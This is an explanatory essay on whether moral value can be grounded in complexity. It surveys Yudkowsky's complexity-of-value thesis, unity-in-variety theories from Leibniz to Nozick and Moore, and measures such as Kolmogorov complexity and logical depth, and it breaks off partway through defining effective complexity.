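# Complexity as a basis for moral value, and the problem of choosing a measure of complexity

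## What would it mean to base moral value on complexity?

On a complexity theory of value, a thing is good to the degree that it is complex, organised or rich in structure. Such theories belong to ethics, but their central term comes from physics, biology and computer science, where researchers have proposed many exact definitions of complexity. Their appeal is easiest to see in cases of irreversible loss. Most people would think it worse for a fire to destroy the last copy of a book than for a bulldozer to flatten a heap of sand, even if nobody planned to read the book. They would think the same about the death of the last members of a species and, far more strongly, about the death of a person. A complexity theorist explains all of these judgements by saying that the book, the species and the person each had an intricate organisation that took a long time to develop and that nobody can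 restore. The heap of sand had almost no organisation and is easy to replace.

In *Universal Ethics*, the philosopher Clément Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye propose basing moral value on complexity. They start by observing that people want to keep, multiply and share living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories. They want an ethics that any agent could use, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that gives a value to any physical object. They point out that a purely human-centred ethics doesn't settle whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet teeming with life. Basing value on complexity gives an answer, because the life there is complex whether or not it matters to any human.

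But the sand heap also had an exact arrangement that nobody can restore. A bucket of sand holds tens of millions of grains, and a record of where each one lay would be far longer than any novel. If a thing's complexity were the amount of information in a full description of it, losing the heap would be worse than losing the book. A theorist who thinks losing the book is worse needs a kind of complexity that the book has and the heap lacks.

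There are also rival explanations of the losses. Books teach and entertain, species feed other species, and people want to go on living and have friends who would grieve for them. To credit complexity itself, the theorist has to claim that it has intrinsic value, meaning value for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. A banknote has hardly any intrinsic value, because people value it almost entirely for what it buys. *Complexity of value* (2016), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, quotes in full the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, but not complexity. A complexity theorist must therefore either add complexity to the list or show that the items already there owe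 their value to it. Vidal and Delahaye lean towards the second, more ambitious option, since they hope to accommodate a wide range of existing values under a single notion.

### Four claims about complexity and morality

People who connect complexity with morality may be making any of four claims:

- Complexity is intrinsically valuable.
- People's moral judgements in fact follow an intuitive sense of complexity.
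- Complexity is evidence of something else that matters, such as a mind.
- Human values are themselves complicated.

Only the claim that complexity is intrinsically valuable is a theory of what is good, and it could be true even if nobody believed it. In its modest form, complexity is one good among several, so a more complex world is better if everything else is equal. In its bold form, complexity is the only good, and happiness, knowledge and justice matter only to the extent that they contribute to it.

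Whether people's moral judgements follow a sense of complexity is a question for psychology. A contributor called Dmytry suggested that they do in *Complexity based moral values*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dmytry meant this as an observation about people, not as advice. Evidence for it would not settle what is good, just as finding that juries give longer sentences to ugly defendants would not show that ugliness deserves punishment. Equally, if complexity is valuable, it does not follow that people's judgements track it. Most people might fail to notice it and therefore care too little about soil and plankton.

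Complexity might be valuable in itself, or it might only be evidence of something else that is valuable, such as a mind. These views are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same choices. An octopus solves puzzles, explores and hides, while a clam does much less. Someone who cares about minds and not about complexity itself will still save the octopus first, since complicated behaviour is a fair sign of a mind. The views lead to different choices once the facts about minds are known. Suppose we could be certain that a hurricane, with all its structure, feels nothing, and that some very simple creature feels pain. Someone who used complexity only as a sign of mind would now give the hurricane's structure no weight, and would not value the creature less for being simple. Someone who thinks complexity is intrinsically valuable would still value the hurricane's structure as much as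 before.

A commenter replying to Dmytry compared complexity to consistency among beliefs. If all your beliefs are correct, they will be consistent, but forcing them into consistency won't make them correct, since you may change a true belief to match a false one. Similarly, the commenter argued, humans value complex things, but the complexity results from what they value and is not something to strive for in itself. The comparison is a good warning, but it doesn't show that complexity lacks intrinsic value, because it assumes that something else makes the complex things good.

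The phrase "ethics of complexity" also has an established use unrelated to basing moral value on complexity. In Woermann and Cilliers's *The ethics of complexity and the complexity of ethics* (2012) and De Roubaix and Cilliers's *Complexity, postmodernism and the bioethical dilemma*, it concerns how to act responsibly when our models leave things out and we cannot fully predict the results of our choices.

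### Complicated values and the value of complexity

The complexity-of-value thesis holds that human values are complicated in the sense of having high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so the thesis implies that any program that captured what humans care about would have to be long. The thesis comes from writing about artificial intelligence, where the worry is that a programmer might try to give a powerful machine a goal in a few lines of code. Yudkowsky contrasts value with the search for truth, which may have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and that match the evidence. On this view, value has no comparable core, and someone who has learned the right answers to many moral questions may still get the next one wrong.

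The article breaks the thesis into parts. The first is that value consists of many independent facts. Yudkowsky imagines a teacher explaining worthwhile happiness to a machine through a series of answers, none of which follows from the earlier ones. The machine first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a simulated world. The teacher then has to explain that relationships should be real, and what a good relationship is.

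Yudkowsky also uses a counting argument to claim that no clever principle will compress these facts. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes but fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 2⁷⁹ has a program at least 10 bytes shorter than itself. (The article gives a much looser bound of one in 1,024.) The count is correct, but it applies to strings picked at random. The first thousand digits of π also look patternless, yet a short program can print them. The argument therefore supports the presumption that anyone who proposes a short formula for human values needs strong evidence for it. Yudkowsky mentions two proposals that he regards as failures, Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to progress in compressing what we perceive.

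The remaining part is fragility, the idea that a small omission from the description of our values can lose nearly everything. The LessWrong Wiki's older entry, also titled *Complexity of value*, gives the example of a future that keeps every human value except novelty, in which people might replay a single best experience for ever. Someone who believes complexity is intrinsically valuable would also condemn that future, because it is so repetitive, but the agreement is accidental. Yudkowsky's own example is a definition of the good life that forgets to require anyone conscious to live it. The resulting world could be arbitrarily complex, so it might be excellent on the bold form of the complexity theory, but Yudkowsky counts it as worth nothing.

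So the fact that our values are complex does not imply that we value complexity, and another reply to Dmytry complained of this confusion. Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) illustrates the difference with an imaginary alien that has all the values of a typical human being and one extra. It wants, orders of magnitude more than anything else, to fill the universe with "orgasmium", the forum's word for matter that does nothing except experience pleasure. While this is out of reach, the alien behaves much like one of us. If it acquires a machine powerful enough to carry out its wishes, it will turn the universe into one pattern repeated everywhere. Its values take at least as long to describe as ours, but the world it prefers is very simple.

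Wei Dai suspects that we may be more like the alien than we think. Anyone with the resources of a galaxy could easily satisfy most of our desires, and perhaps only a few would take more resources to satisfy. Those few would then shape most of the future, however many others we have. This assumes that our values add up separately. If they multiply, so that pleasure without friendship counts for little, the easily satisfied ones would still help shape the future. Wei Dai leaves open which is true of us.

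A person can also believe that complexity has intrinsic value and reject the complexity-of-value thesis. A being whose only wish was for the universe to contain as much complexity as possible, by some measure with a one-line definition, would have values that fit on one line. Anyone who accepts the bold form of the theory and thinks that humans, on reflection, share its single goal has to reject the thesis. The LessWrong Wiki entry notes in passing a way to keep both the theory and the thesis: perhaps not everything humans value is morally relevant, and the part that is relevant is simple.

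Simple goals can also have complex results. The definition of a win at the board game Go takes a few lines, yet the pursuit of it has produced centuries of opening theory and enormous playing programs. Whether to call these results complex depends on the definition, though. Take a goal and a finite set of possible outcomes. A short program can check every outcome in turn and print the one that serves the goal best, which means that

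K(best outcome) ≤ K(goal) + K(set of outcomes) + a constant,

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. If the goal and the set both have short descriptions, so does the best outcome, no matter how intricate it looks or how long the program would have to run to find it. By this standard a perfect strategy for Go is simple. Most people would say that it is nothing of the sort, and they would have some other notion of complexity in mind.

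### Which measure, and by what right?

A complexity measure is a rule that assigns a number to an object or system to represent how complex it is. A theory that makes goodness depend on complexity cannot be used to make definite moral judgments until its defenders pick a measure. Vidal and Delahaye discuss a proposal by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures complexity by the rate at which energy flows through a system, divided by its mass. They observe that no energy flows through a painting in the relevant sense, so by Chaisson's measure a painting has no complexity and, for anyone who values things by their complexity, no worth. Kolmogorov complexity has a different drawback, since random strings score highest. Vidal and Delahaye choose logical depth, which is roughly the amount of computation needed to produce a thing from its shortest description, and they grant that other measures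 would lead to somewhat different ethics.

The difficulty also arises outside ethics. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks why the universe contains interesting structures such as galaxies and brains now, when it began as a nearly uniform soup of particles and will end as another. Entropy, or disorder, rises throughout, so interesting structure must be something other than order or disorder. Aaronson says that explaining this pattern first requires a plausible formal definition of "complexity".

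A physicist can judge a definition by the laws it helps to state. A moral theorist needs another test, and the obvious one is agreement with our considered judgements. These are moral judgements that we make carefully and under good conditions (not in anger, for example, or with money at stake), and still hold after reflection. A measure's fit is how closely its ranking of cases agrees with these judgements. We judge that a person has more moral value than an ant, and an ant more than a bucket of sand, so a measure that ranks the sand highest fits badly on those cases.

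Someone who bases moral value on complexity has to choose a measure of complexity and justify that choice. If they try many measures and keep the one that best fits our moral judgements, they can be accused of circular reasoning, since the measure was supposed to ground those judgements. Choosing a measure on other grounds, such as mathematical elegance or usefulness in biology, avoids this objection but leaves it unclear why the resulting number should matter morally.

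In the discussion under Dmytry's post, a commenter who appears to be Wei Dai, probably writing in the spring of 2012, doubted that anyone could meet these demands. The commenter said that linking our values to complexity is an idea that "occurs to a lot of smart people" but does not seem to lead anywhere interesting. Nobody, according to the comment, had produced a formal definition of complexity that explained the values we appear to have, or a good argument that there must be one. This was a forum comment, not a survey of the literature, and Vidal and Delahaye have since proposed a formal definition that they believe explains much of what we value. It is harder to show that a suitable definition must exist. If the complexity-of-value thesis is true of our considered judgements, any measure short enough to write down will disagree with some of them, and the measure's defenders will have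 to explain why we should revise those judgements.

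## How did philosophers define value as unity in variety?

Many philosophers have thought that the best things have many different parts and something that binds them into one whole, a combination they call "unity in variety" or "unity in diversity". By this standard, a heap of sand has too little order and a blank wall has too little detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early version from Plotinus, who wrote in the third century that form makes things beautiful by turning a diversity of parts into a unity. Later theories differ over what has to vary, what unifies it, and whether the result is beauty, a perfect world or intrinsic value.

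### Leibniz and Hutcheson

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz applied the idea to the whole universe in the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). He argued in section 6 that God could not have made a world without order. If someone scatters points at random over a sheet of paper, a single formula still exists for a line that passes through all of them in the order the person drew them. Every possible world therefore follows some rule, but the rule may be so complicated that whatever obeys it "passes for random". Leibniz held that God chose the most perfect world, the one that is simplest in its hypotheses (roughly, its laws of nature) and richest in phenomena. In his view, the laws unify the varied phenomena, and the perfection belongs to the world as a whole.

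The sand heap falls short of this ideal because only an enormously long rule would fix the position of every grain. A universe containing one drifting atom would also fall short, because it would have simple laws but almost no phenomena. Leibniz cannot mean Kolmogorov complexity by richness, because a varied history that follows from short laws and a short description of the starting conditions has low Kolmogorov complexity, as does a perfect strategy for Go.

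Leibniz compares God to an architect who wants a building that is both complete and efficient to construct. The online course notes *Leibniz: Discourse on Metaphysics* call this a "balancing act", since the easiest building to construct would be plain and a building with everything in it would be very complicated. God would have nothing to balance if one possible world were both the simplest and the richest. But if one extra law would double the variety of phenomena, God would have to decide whether the variety was worth the extra law, and Leibniz doesn't say how.

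Francis Hutcheson argued in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725) that the figures that give us the idea of beauty seem to be those with "Uniformity amidst Variety". He held that if two figures are equally uniform, the more varied one is more beautiful, and if they are equally varied, the more uniform one is. By this rule, a regular hexagon is more beautiful than a square because it is just as regular and has more sides. A square is more beautiful than a lozenge, which has the same number of sides but unequal angles. Hutcheson used the same principle to explain the beauty of nature, but he listed grandeur, novelty and sanctity as separate reasons why objects please us. He based virtue on benevolence, so he was not offering uniformity amidst variety as a theory of moral value.

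Hutcheson came close to giving a formula. He wrote that beauty is in a "compound Ratio" of uniformity and variety, and in the mathematics of the time a compound ratio was a product. Taken literally, this means

beauty = uniformity × variety,

up to a constant. Such a formula would settle every comparison, including the awkward one between a square and an irregular hexagon, if we had numbers to put into it. Hutcheson provided none. We can count sides, but it is unclear whether a figure with twelve sides has twice the variety of one with six, or how many times more uniform a square is than a lozenge.

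### Whitehead and Hartshorne

Alfred North Whitehead, in *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), applied the idea of unity in variety to experiences instead of figures. He defined beauty as the mutual adaptation of the factors in an "occasion of experience", his term for the momentary events he considered the basic constituents of reality. The variety comes from the feelings and their objects, and the unity comes from their adaptation to each other. In the minor form of beauty, the feelings in an occasion don't inhibit one another, so there is no painful clash. The major form adds contrasts, which make the component feelings more intense. For example, a sustained chord might have the minor form and a fugue, whose voices stand out against one another, the major form.

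Whitehead measured the perfection of an experience by its "strength", which has two factors. Massiveness is variety of detail with effective contrast. Intensity proper is magnitude regardless of variety, though Whitehead thought that the greatest intensity depends on massiveness. The Whitehead Research Project's *Cosmological and Civilized Harmonies* (2008) gives Whitehead's favourite example, Chartres Cathedral, where nearly four thousand statues keep their individual characters and still belong to one building. But Constantin Brancusi's sculptures of birds achieve a great deal with hardly any detail. According to the Whitehead Research Project, the best art usually has as much of both factors as possible, and there is no formula for the mixture. Whitehead believed that everything real consists of occasions of experience, so his account of beauty is also an account of value throughout the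 world.

Charles Hartshorne, who developed Whitehead's philosophy, thought that beauty depended on more than unity in variety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Hartshorne*, he placed beauty at the middle of two scales, one running from order to disorder and the other from complexity to simplicity. This contradicts Hutcheson, whose rule always counts more variety as an improvement if uniformity stays the same. On Hartshorne's view, adding complexity to a thing that is already too complex makes it less beautiful. Hartshorne also held that only a sufficiently complex and trained mind can appreciate beauty. If the right amount of complexity depends on the audience, then an object has no single score that a theory of value could use.

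Hartshorne considered aesthetic values more basic than ethical ones. When a lion kills an antelope, the event is good for the lions and bad for the antelope, but he thought moral judgement was out of place, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We still need a further argument to get from a theory of beauty to a conclusion about what we morally ought to protect. If a cathedral and a garden shed were both on fire, and a child was inside the shed, someone could agree that the cathedral was far more beautiful and still run to the shed first.

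### Nozick's theory of organic unity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick applies unity in variety to intrinsic value in general. He calls this property organic unity and proposes that a thing is intrinsically valuable in proportion to its organic unity. His rule, quoted in Wang's *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* (2007), is that organic unity increases with the diversity of the material if the tightness of the unification stays fixed, and with the tightness if the diversity stays fixed. Nozick adds that more diverse material is harder to unify to a given degree, so an artist or an organism that gains diversity risks losing unity.

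The amount of diversity depends on the ways the parts can differ, and the amount of unity depends on the relations between them. The relations must also depend on those differences. A sack can hold a shoe, a trumpet and a cabbage together, but it would hold any three objects of the same size just as well. A good plot unites a miser, an heir and a detective through their differences, since the miser's greed gives the heir a motive and the detective a case. Nozick also says that an organic unity does something to maintain itself, while a heap does not.

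Nozick supports the theory by starting from rankings that he expects readers to share and looking for the property that best explains them. People rate artworks that unify diverse material above monotonous ones, and they prefer scientific theories that unify diverse data. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), by a philosophy blogger, gives the example of Newton's theory, which is better than Kepler's because it explains falling bodies and tides as well as the orbits of planets. Nozick also ranks people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks. Biologists who study organisms as wholes find more complicated and tightly regulated patterns in the animals that they call higher, so the order of organic unity seems to match the order of value.

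According to Wang, Nozick would have been more than happy if organic unity accounted for 90 percent of the variation in intrinsic value, and he thought that even 60 percent would be a significant start. He had no data behind these figures, which express only how much he hoped to explain. He allowed that other things, such as pleasure, might be valuable too. He also believed that we often cannot compare the diversity or unity of things from different realms. There may be no answer to whether a wolf has more organic unity than a string quartet, and then, on his theory, there is no answer to which has more value.

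Besides the rankings, Nozick offers conditions that a basic dimension of value must satisfy. One is that valuing valuable things must itself be valuable. Organic unity meets it, he argues, because "celebrate", "promote" and "care for" are verbs of unity. A person who cares for a forest forms a new whole with it, while a person who burns it down breaks something apart. But a hedonist could satisfy the same condition, since people often enjoy other people's enjoyment. Nozick also requires that value be alluring, but the blogger read the relevant pages several times and found no argument that organic unity explains the allure.

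Nozick's example of a phonograph record shows how much organic unity differs from an abstract measure of pattern. The grooves of the record have the same structure as the performance, yet Nozick denies that the record, as a physical object, has an especially high degree of organic unity. Relations that unify sounds may do little to unify a piece of plastic. A computational measure that scores strings of symbols would give the performance and the record the same score if the same string described both. Nozick can give them different scores, but only by judging which relations are important in each realm. If that judgement depends on which object seems more valuable, then organic unity doesn't explain why that object is more valuable.

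### Exceptions, evils and critics

Nozick's treatment of apparent exceptions in art has a similar problem. Henry James counted *War and Peace* among the "large loose baggy monsters" of fiction, and a theory that rewards tight construction might seem to favour Flaubert over Tolstoy. Nozick replies that the magnitude and importance of a work's themes count towards the diversity it unifies. He adds that some of this diversity can lie outside the work, citing Picasso's line drawings. These replies let the theory fit accepted rankings of art, but they make it harder to test. Calling a theme important is already a value judgement, and if diversity can lie outside a work, a defender can claim that almost any admired work has enough of it.

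Evil institutions are a more serious problem. A concentration camp can be highly organised, with many specialised parts working closely together. Nozick treats disvalue as a force opposed to organic unity, rather than its mere absence, and he points out that the camp aims to destroy organic unity. Wang reports that Nozick considered either counting the camp's high score as negative or denying that the camp scores highly on the dimension of goodness. Nozick seems to have preferred the second option. Neither follows from his rule about diversity and tightness. The camp's aim has terrible effects on its victims, but it need not loosen the relations between the guards, the railway and the files. If the rule alone determined intrinsic value, the camp's organisation would be a good feature outweighed by greater evils, whereas most people would say that it made the camp worse.

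In a 1996 book on Nozick that Wang discusses, Simon Hailwood complains that Nozick never explains in enough detail how unity and diversity are related. Hailwood also mentions bad art and oppressive societies, which may achieve unity by ignoring differences instead of bringing them together. Nozick's requirement that the relations make use of the differences partly answers this objection, since a state that forces everyone to dress and think alike reduces its diversity. The requirement is less helpful against a caste system, which assigns each group a different role and binds the groups tightly together.

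Wang replies to the charge of vagueness by building organic unity into utilitarian theories. The first is R. M. Hare's, which holds that the best everyday rules are those whose acceptance satisfies people's preferences most fully overall. Parents might teach their children to visit art museums instead of playing the video game Doom, and if this satisfied more preferences in the long run, pursuing organic unity would be justified. The puzzle about the camps would also disappear, because we would only need to ask which rules lead to disasters. But Wang accepts that organic unity would then have only instrumental value, which gives up the claim that it is valuable for its own sake. Wang's alternative, David Brink's utilitarianism, could keep that claim by including organic unity in a list of intrinsic goods. Anyone adding up the goods would still need to know how much organic unity each thing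 has, so Hailwood's complaint would apply again.

The blogger mainly objects to Nozick's evidence. Nozick cites writers who agree with him about art, biology and science, but does not survey those fields or answer the people who disagree. The blogger finds the claim about science plausible and the claim about art doubtful, and prefers films with simple stories that provoke a lot of thought. The theory also threatens the idea that human beings have equal worth, since people probably differ in how much diversity they unify. Organic unity also lacks the immediate appeal of pleasure, which seems obviously good to anyone who has felt it. Even so, the blogger concludes that organic unity may be an important dimension of value.

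### Moore's organic unities

G. E. Moore used the phrase "organic unity" in a different sense, reserving "organic" for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that we must not assume the two are equal. His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and mere consciousness may have little value too, but being conscious of the beautiful object is very good. A whole can also be worse than the sum, as when two bad things form a whole that is much worse than their combined badness. Moore said that his use of "organic" would imply nothing about causal relations between the parts.

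Moore's principle is a claim about how values combine, so even a philosopher who thought unity added nothing to a thing's value could accept it. If Nozick is right, Moore's principle must be true, since atoms with almost no organic unity can form a person with a great deal of it.

One of Moore's own examples even counts against Nozick, because in it a closer connection between the parts makes the whole worse. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes malicious pleasure, in which one person enjoys another's suffering. Pleasure seems good and suffering bad, but in this case the two together seem at least as bad as the suffering alone. If the first person had instead been enjoying a song, unaware of the other's pain, the pleasure and the pain would have been less connected and the situation would have been better.

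Some philosophers reject Moore's reading of such cases. They may say, as Kant would, that pleasure in another's suffering was never good in the first place, so the suffering has no good to outweigh. Others say that being pleased has no value until we specify what the person is pleased about. Heathwood suggests that moves like these might save the simple view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He also discusses the claim that a life of varied days is better than one in which every day is the same, even if each day is equally good on its own. In the debate about Moore, this claim comes closest to the view that variety is valuable. But critics suspect that we prefer the varied life because we imagine the monotonous one would be boring.

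### How much diversity is worth how much unity?

Nozick's rule can rank two things when one is at least as diverse and as unified as the other, and more so in at least one of these respects. A person and a worm may be such a pair. The rule doesn't settle how to rank two things when one is more diverse and the other more unified, and neither do the theories of Leibniz, Whitehead or Hartshorne.

Suppose that a drought forces a conservation agency to let one of two lakes dry up. The small lake has 400 species, each of which depends on 9 others on average. The large lake has 900 species, but each depends on only 5 others. Let diversity be the number of species in hundreds, and let unity be the average number of dependencies. The small lake then scores 4 for diversity and 9 for unity, and the large lake scores 9 and 5. The agency could combine the scores in several ways:

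| Rule for combining the scores | Small lake | Large lake | Lake to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% diversity + 50% unity | 6.5 | 7.0 | Large |
| 40% diversity + 60% unity | 7.0 | 6.6 | Small |
| Diversity × unity | 36 | 45 | Large |
| Square root of diversity × unity | 18 | 15 | Small |

With weighted averages, the lakes' ranking reverses when the weight on diversity passes 4/9, about 44 percent. Under all four rules, a lake's value rises if it becomes more diverse without losing unity, or more unified without losing diversity, so all four are compatible with Nozick's conditions. Hutcheson's compound ratio would exclude the weighted averages, but the third and fourth rules are both products. They differ only in that the fourth assumes diversity grows more slowly than the number of species, which is reasonable if the nine-hundredth species adds less diversity than the second. Without a way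 to choose between these rules, the agency could know every fact about both lakes and still not know which to save.

Nozick could reply that neither lake is more valuable, since he never promised a sharp ranking of everything and accepts that things from different realms may be incomparable. But these lakes belong to the same realm, and a theory of value ought to help with the agency's question. To answer it, someone has to choose the weights and the scale of diversity, and give a reason for the choice other than already wanting to save a particular lake.

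## What do the main measures of complexity measure?

Nozick never explained how to put numbers on diversity and unity. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have proposed numerical measures of complexity, several of which apply to anything a computer can store. These researchers designed their measures for technical purposes, such as shortening messages, defining randomness or explaining how life could arise from simple matter, and not to measure value.

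Most of these measures apply to strings, which are finite sequences of 0s and 1s. A string can represent a novel, a genome or the positions of the grains in a heap of sand, once somebody has chosen a code and a level of detail. A program is a string that a computer reads as instructions. A universal machine is a computer that can run any other computer's programs, given a translator. In the formulas below, U is a fixed universal machine and |p| is the length of a program p in bits. Choosing a different universal machine changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator.

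Four strings of a million bits each will show how the measures differ:

- **Zeros:** a million 0s.
- **Coin flips:** the results of a million tosses of a fair coin.
- **π:** the first million binary digits of π.
- **Game answers:** for each of a million positions in a very hard board game, a 1 if the first player can force a win and a 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a short program can work out the game answers, but only by searching for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and that any much faster program must already contain most of the answers. Suppose also that the answers show no pattern to someone who doesn't know the game.

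### Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Claude Shannon wanted to know how short messages could be on average. If a source produces outcome i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

bits, and no code can use fewer bits per outcome on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate H, and anyone with a long enough sample can estimate it.

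Entropy, however, is a property of a source, not of a single string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce a run of 1s as any particular irregular sequence of the same length, so Shannon's theory assigns both the same information. To score one string, we have to guess its source. If we guess from the proportions of 0s and 1s, the zeros have an entropy of 0 and the other three strings have about a million bits each. The string 010101... also has about a million bits, unless we count pairs or longer blocks as well.

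Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, applies to single strings. As a formula, it is

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Mathematicians use it to define randomness, calling a string random if no program much shorter than the string outputs it. A program that prints a million zeros needs a loop and the number one million, which together might take 50 bits. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs about a million bits. A program for the first million bits of π might take 1,000 bits. A program for a million bits of answers about a game might take 5,000, if it contains the rules and an exhaustive search. These lengths are illustrative, but no reasonable choice of machine to run the programs would bring π or the game answers anywhere near the coin flips.

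In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett regards Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of randomness. Organised objects usually contain less information than random ones of the same size, because the need to function constrains them. He adds that much of the information in a genome consists of "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different.

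No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeded 10¹⁰⁰ bits. The second program would be far shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, but by definition no program that short can print that string. Researchers therefore estimate Kolmogorov complexity with file compression, which gives an upper bound. The common compression program gzip reduces the zeros to a few hundred bytes, but it leaves π at about 125,000 bytes, the same as the coin flips. If the shortest program for π has 1,000 bits, that estimate is a thousand times too high.

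### Logical depth

Bennett wanted a measure that would be high for living things and their products and low for crystals and gases. He looked for evidence of a long history. A fossil is hard to explain except as the result of a long evolution, whereas a single hammer blow explains the intricate matching surfaces of a piece of broken glass.

The simplest way to formalise this idea is to take the running time of the shortest program for x. As *Kolmogorov Last Discovery* (2023) recounts, Bennett saw a difficulty: the shortest program may be only a few bits shorter than another that is much faster. He therefore allowed some extra length. In one common version, the logical depth of x at significance level b is

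D_b(x) = min{t : U(p) = x in t steps, for some p with |p| ≤ K(x) + b}.

The justification is that the probability of producing a particular program by choosing bits at random halves with each extra bit of length. A program b bits longer than the shortest is therefore 2ᵇ times less likely, and if b is large enough we may dismiss it as an explanation of how x arose. Bennett's own definition adds up the probabilities of all the programs that output x. He calls x "t deep with b bits confidence" if programs that finish within t steps contribute less than a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the total.

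The zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The coin flips are also shallow because their shortest program more or less contains them and only has to copy them out. When b is 10,000 bits, both have a depth of around a million steps, while the game answers have a depth of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, steps.

The game answers are assumed to be deep, but Bennett describes a string that can be proved deep. A program simulates every computation of fewer than 2ᴺ steps and prints the first N-bit string that these computations produce with a probability below 2⁻ᴺᐟ². When N is a million, the string has a depth of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, with nearly half a million bits of confidence, but no physical computer could run the program.

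Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result known as the "slow growth law". Age alone doesn't produce depth. An old rock may contain isotopes that reveal its age, but it is shallow if a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels based another measure, thermodynamic depth, on an object's physical history. The same rock may have a large thermodynamic depth because its formation dissipated so much energy.

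Logical depth is also uncomputable. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a practical substitute, the time a computer takes to decompress a compressed file. But a standard compressor finds no pattern in the game answers, so it stores them unchanged, and decompression is immediate. The substitute can only detect depth that comes from patterns the compressor can find.

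Even if we could compute depth exactly, it might miss some kinds of organisation. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) argues that a highly organised object may be shallow if its organisation consists mainly of a large amount of information that a computer can unpack quickly. A detailed wiring diagram, for example, could have thousands of connections that all matter but take no lengthy calculation to produce.

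### How deep is π?

Vidal and Delahaye, who base their ethics on logical depth, give the first million digits of π as an example of a string with large depth. Bennett encouraged this view in his 1988 paper on logical depth, whose abstract (reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025) lists the digits of π and the human body as things with internal evidence of a nontrivial history. In *Complexity in the Universe*, however, he writes only that the second million digits have "the possibility of being deep" and that this is unproven.

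Let n be the number of binary digits, so that n is a million and log₂ n is about 20. A simple program can add up a series with roughly n terms, doing about n steps of arithmetic on each, which comes to n² or 10¹² steps. But *A Fast Self-correcting π Algorithm* (2019) describes methods that take only about log n times as long as multiplying two n-bit numbers. Multiplication takes at most about n log n steps, so the digits take at most about

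n(log₂ n)² = 1,000,000 × 20² = 4 × 10⁸

steps, ignoring constant factors. The Chudnovsky algorithm, which programmers have used to compute 31.4 trillion digits, takes up to log n times longer, or 8 × 10⁹ steps.

A faster program has to include instructions for fast multiplication, so it is longer. Suppose it has 6,000 bits:

| Program for a million bits of π | Length in bits | Running time in steps |
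|---|---|---|
| Simple series | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Fast algorithm | 6,000 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Copy of the digits | slightly over 1,000,000 | 10⁶ |

If we consider only these programs, the depth of π is 10¹² at b = 0. Once b reaches 5,000, the fast algorithm is short enough to count, and the depth falls to 4 × 10⁸. It falls to 10⁶ only when b is large enough to allow a program that contains all the digits. At b = 10,000, π is 400 times deeper than the zeros, but the game answers are about 10²⁹² times deeper than π. The factor of 400 comes from (log₂ n)², which is only about 1,600 even for a trillion digits.

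Vidal and Delahaye define depth as the running time of the shortest program and leave out b. By their definition, π would score 10¹² if the simple program were one bit shorter than the fast one and 4 × 10⁸ if it were one bit longer. The score would differ by a factor of 2,500 even though the digits were the same.

Including b does not remove every such jump. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs an infinite sequence of strings whose depth, at suitable values of b, grows faster than any computable function. Raising each b by 1 makes the depth computable. Someone who uses depth to compare objects therefore has to choose b, and for some objects the choice changes the depth enormously.

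### Effective complexity and sophistication

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a different measure, effective complexity, which is the length of a description of an object's regularities and leaves out whatever is random. In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008), Ay, Müller and Szkoła made the idea precise by imagining a scientist who has some data and wants a theory of the process that produced it.

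A theory is a probability distribution E over strings. Its total information is K(E) + H(E), the length of the theory plus the uncertainty it leaves. A good theory makes x a typical outcome and has total information no more than a fixed allowance Δ above K(x). The effective complexity of x is the length of the shortest good theory:

ℰ(x) = min{K(E) : x is typical of E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ}.

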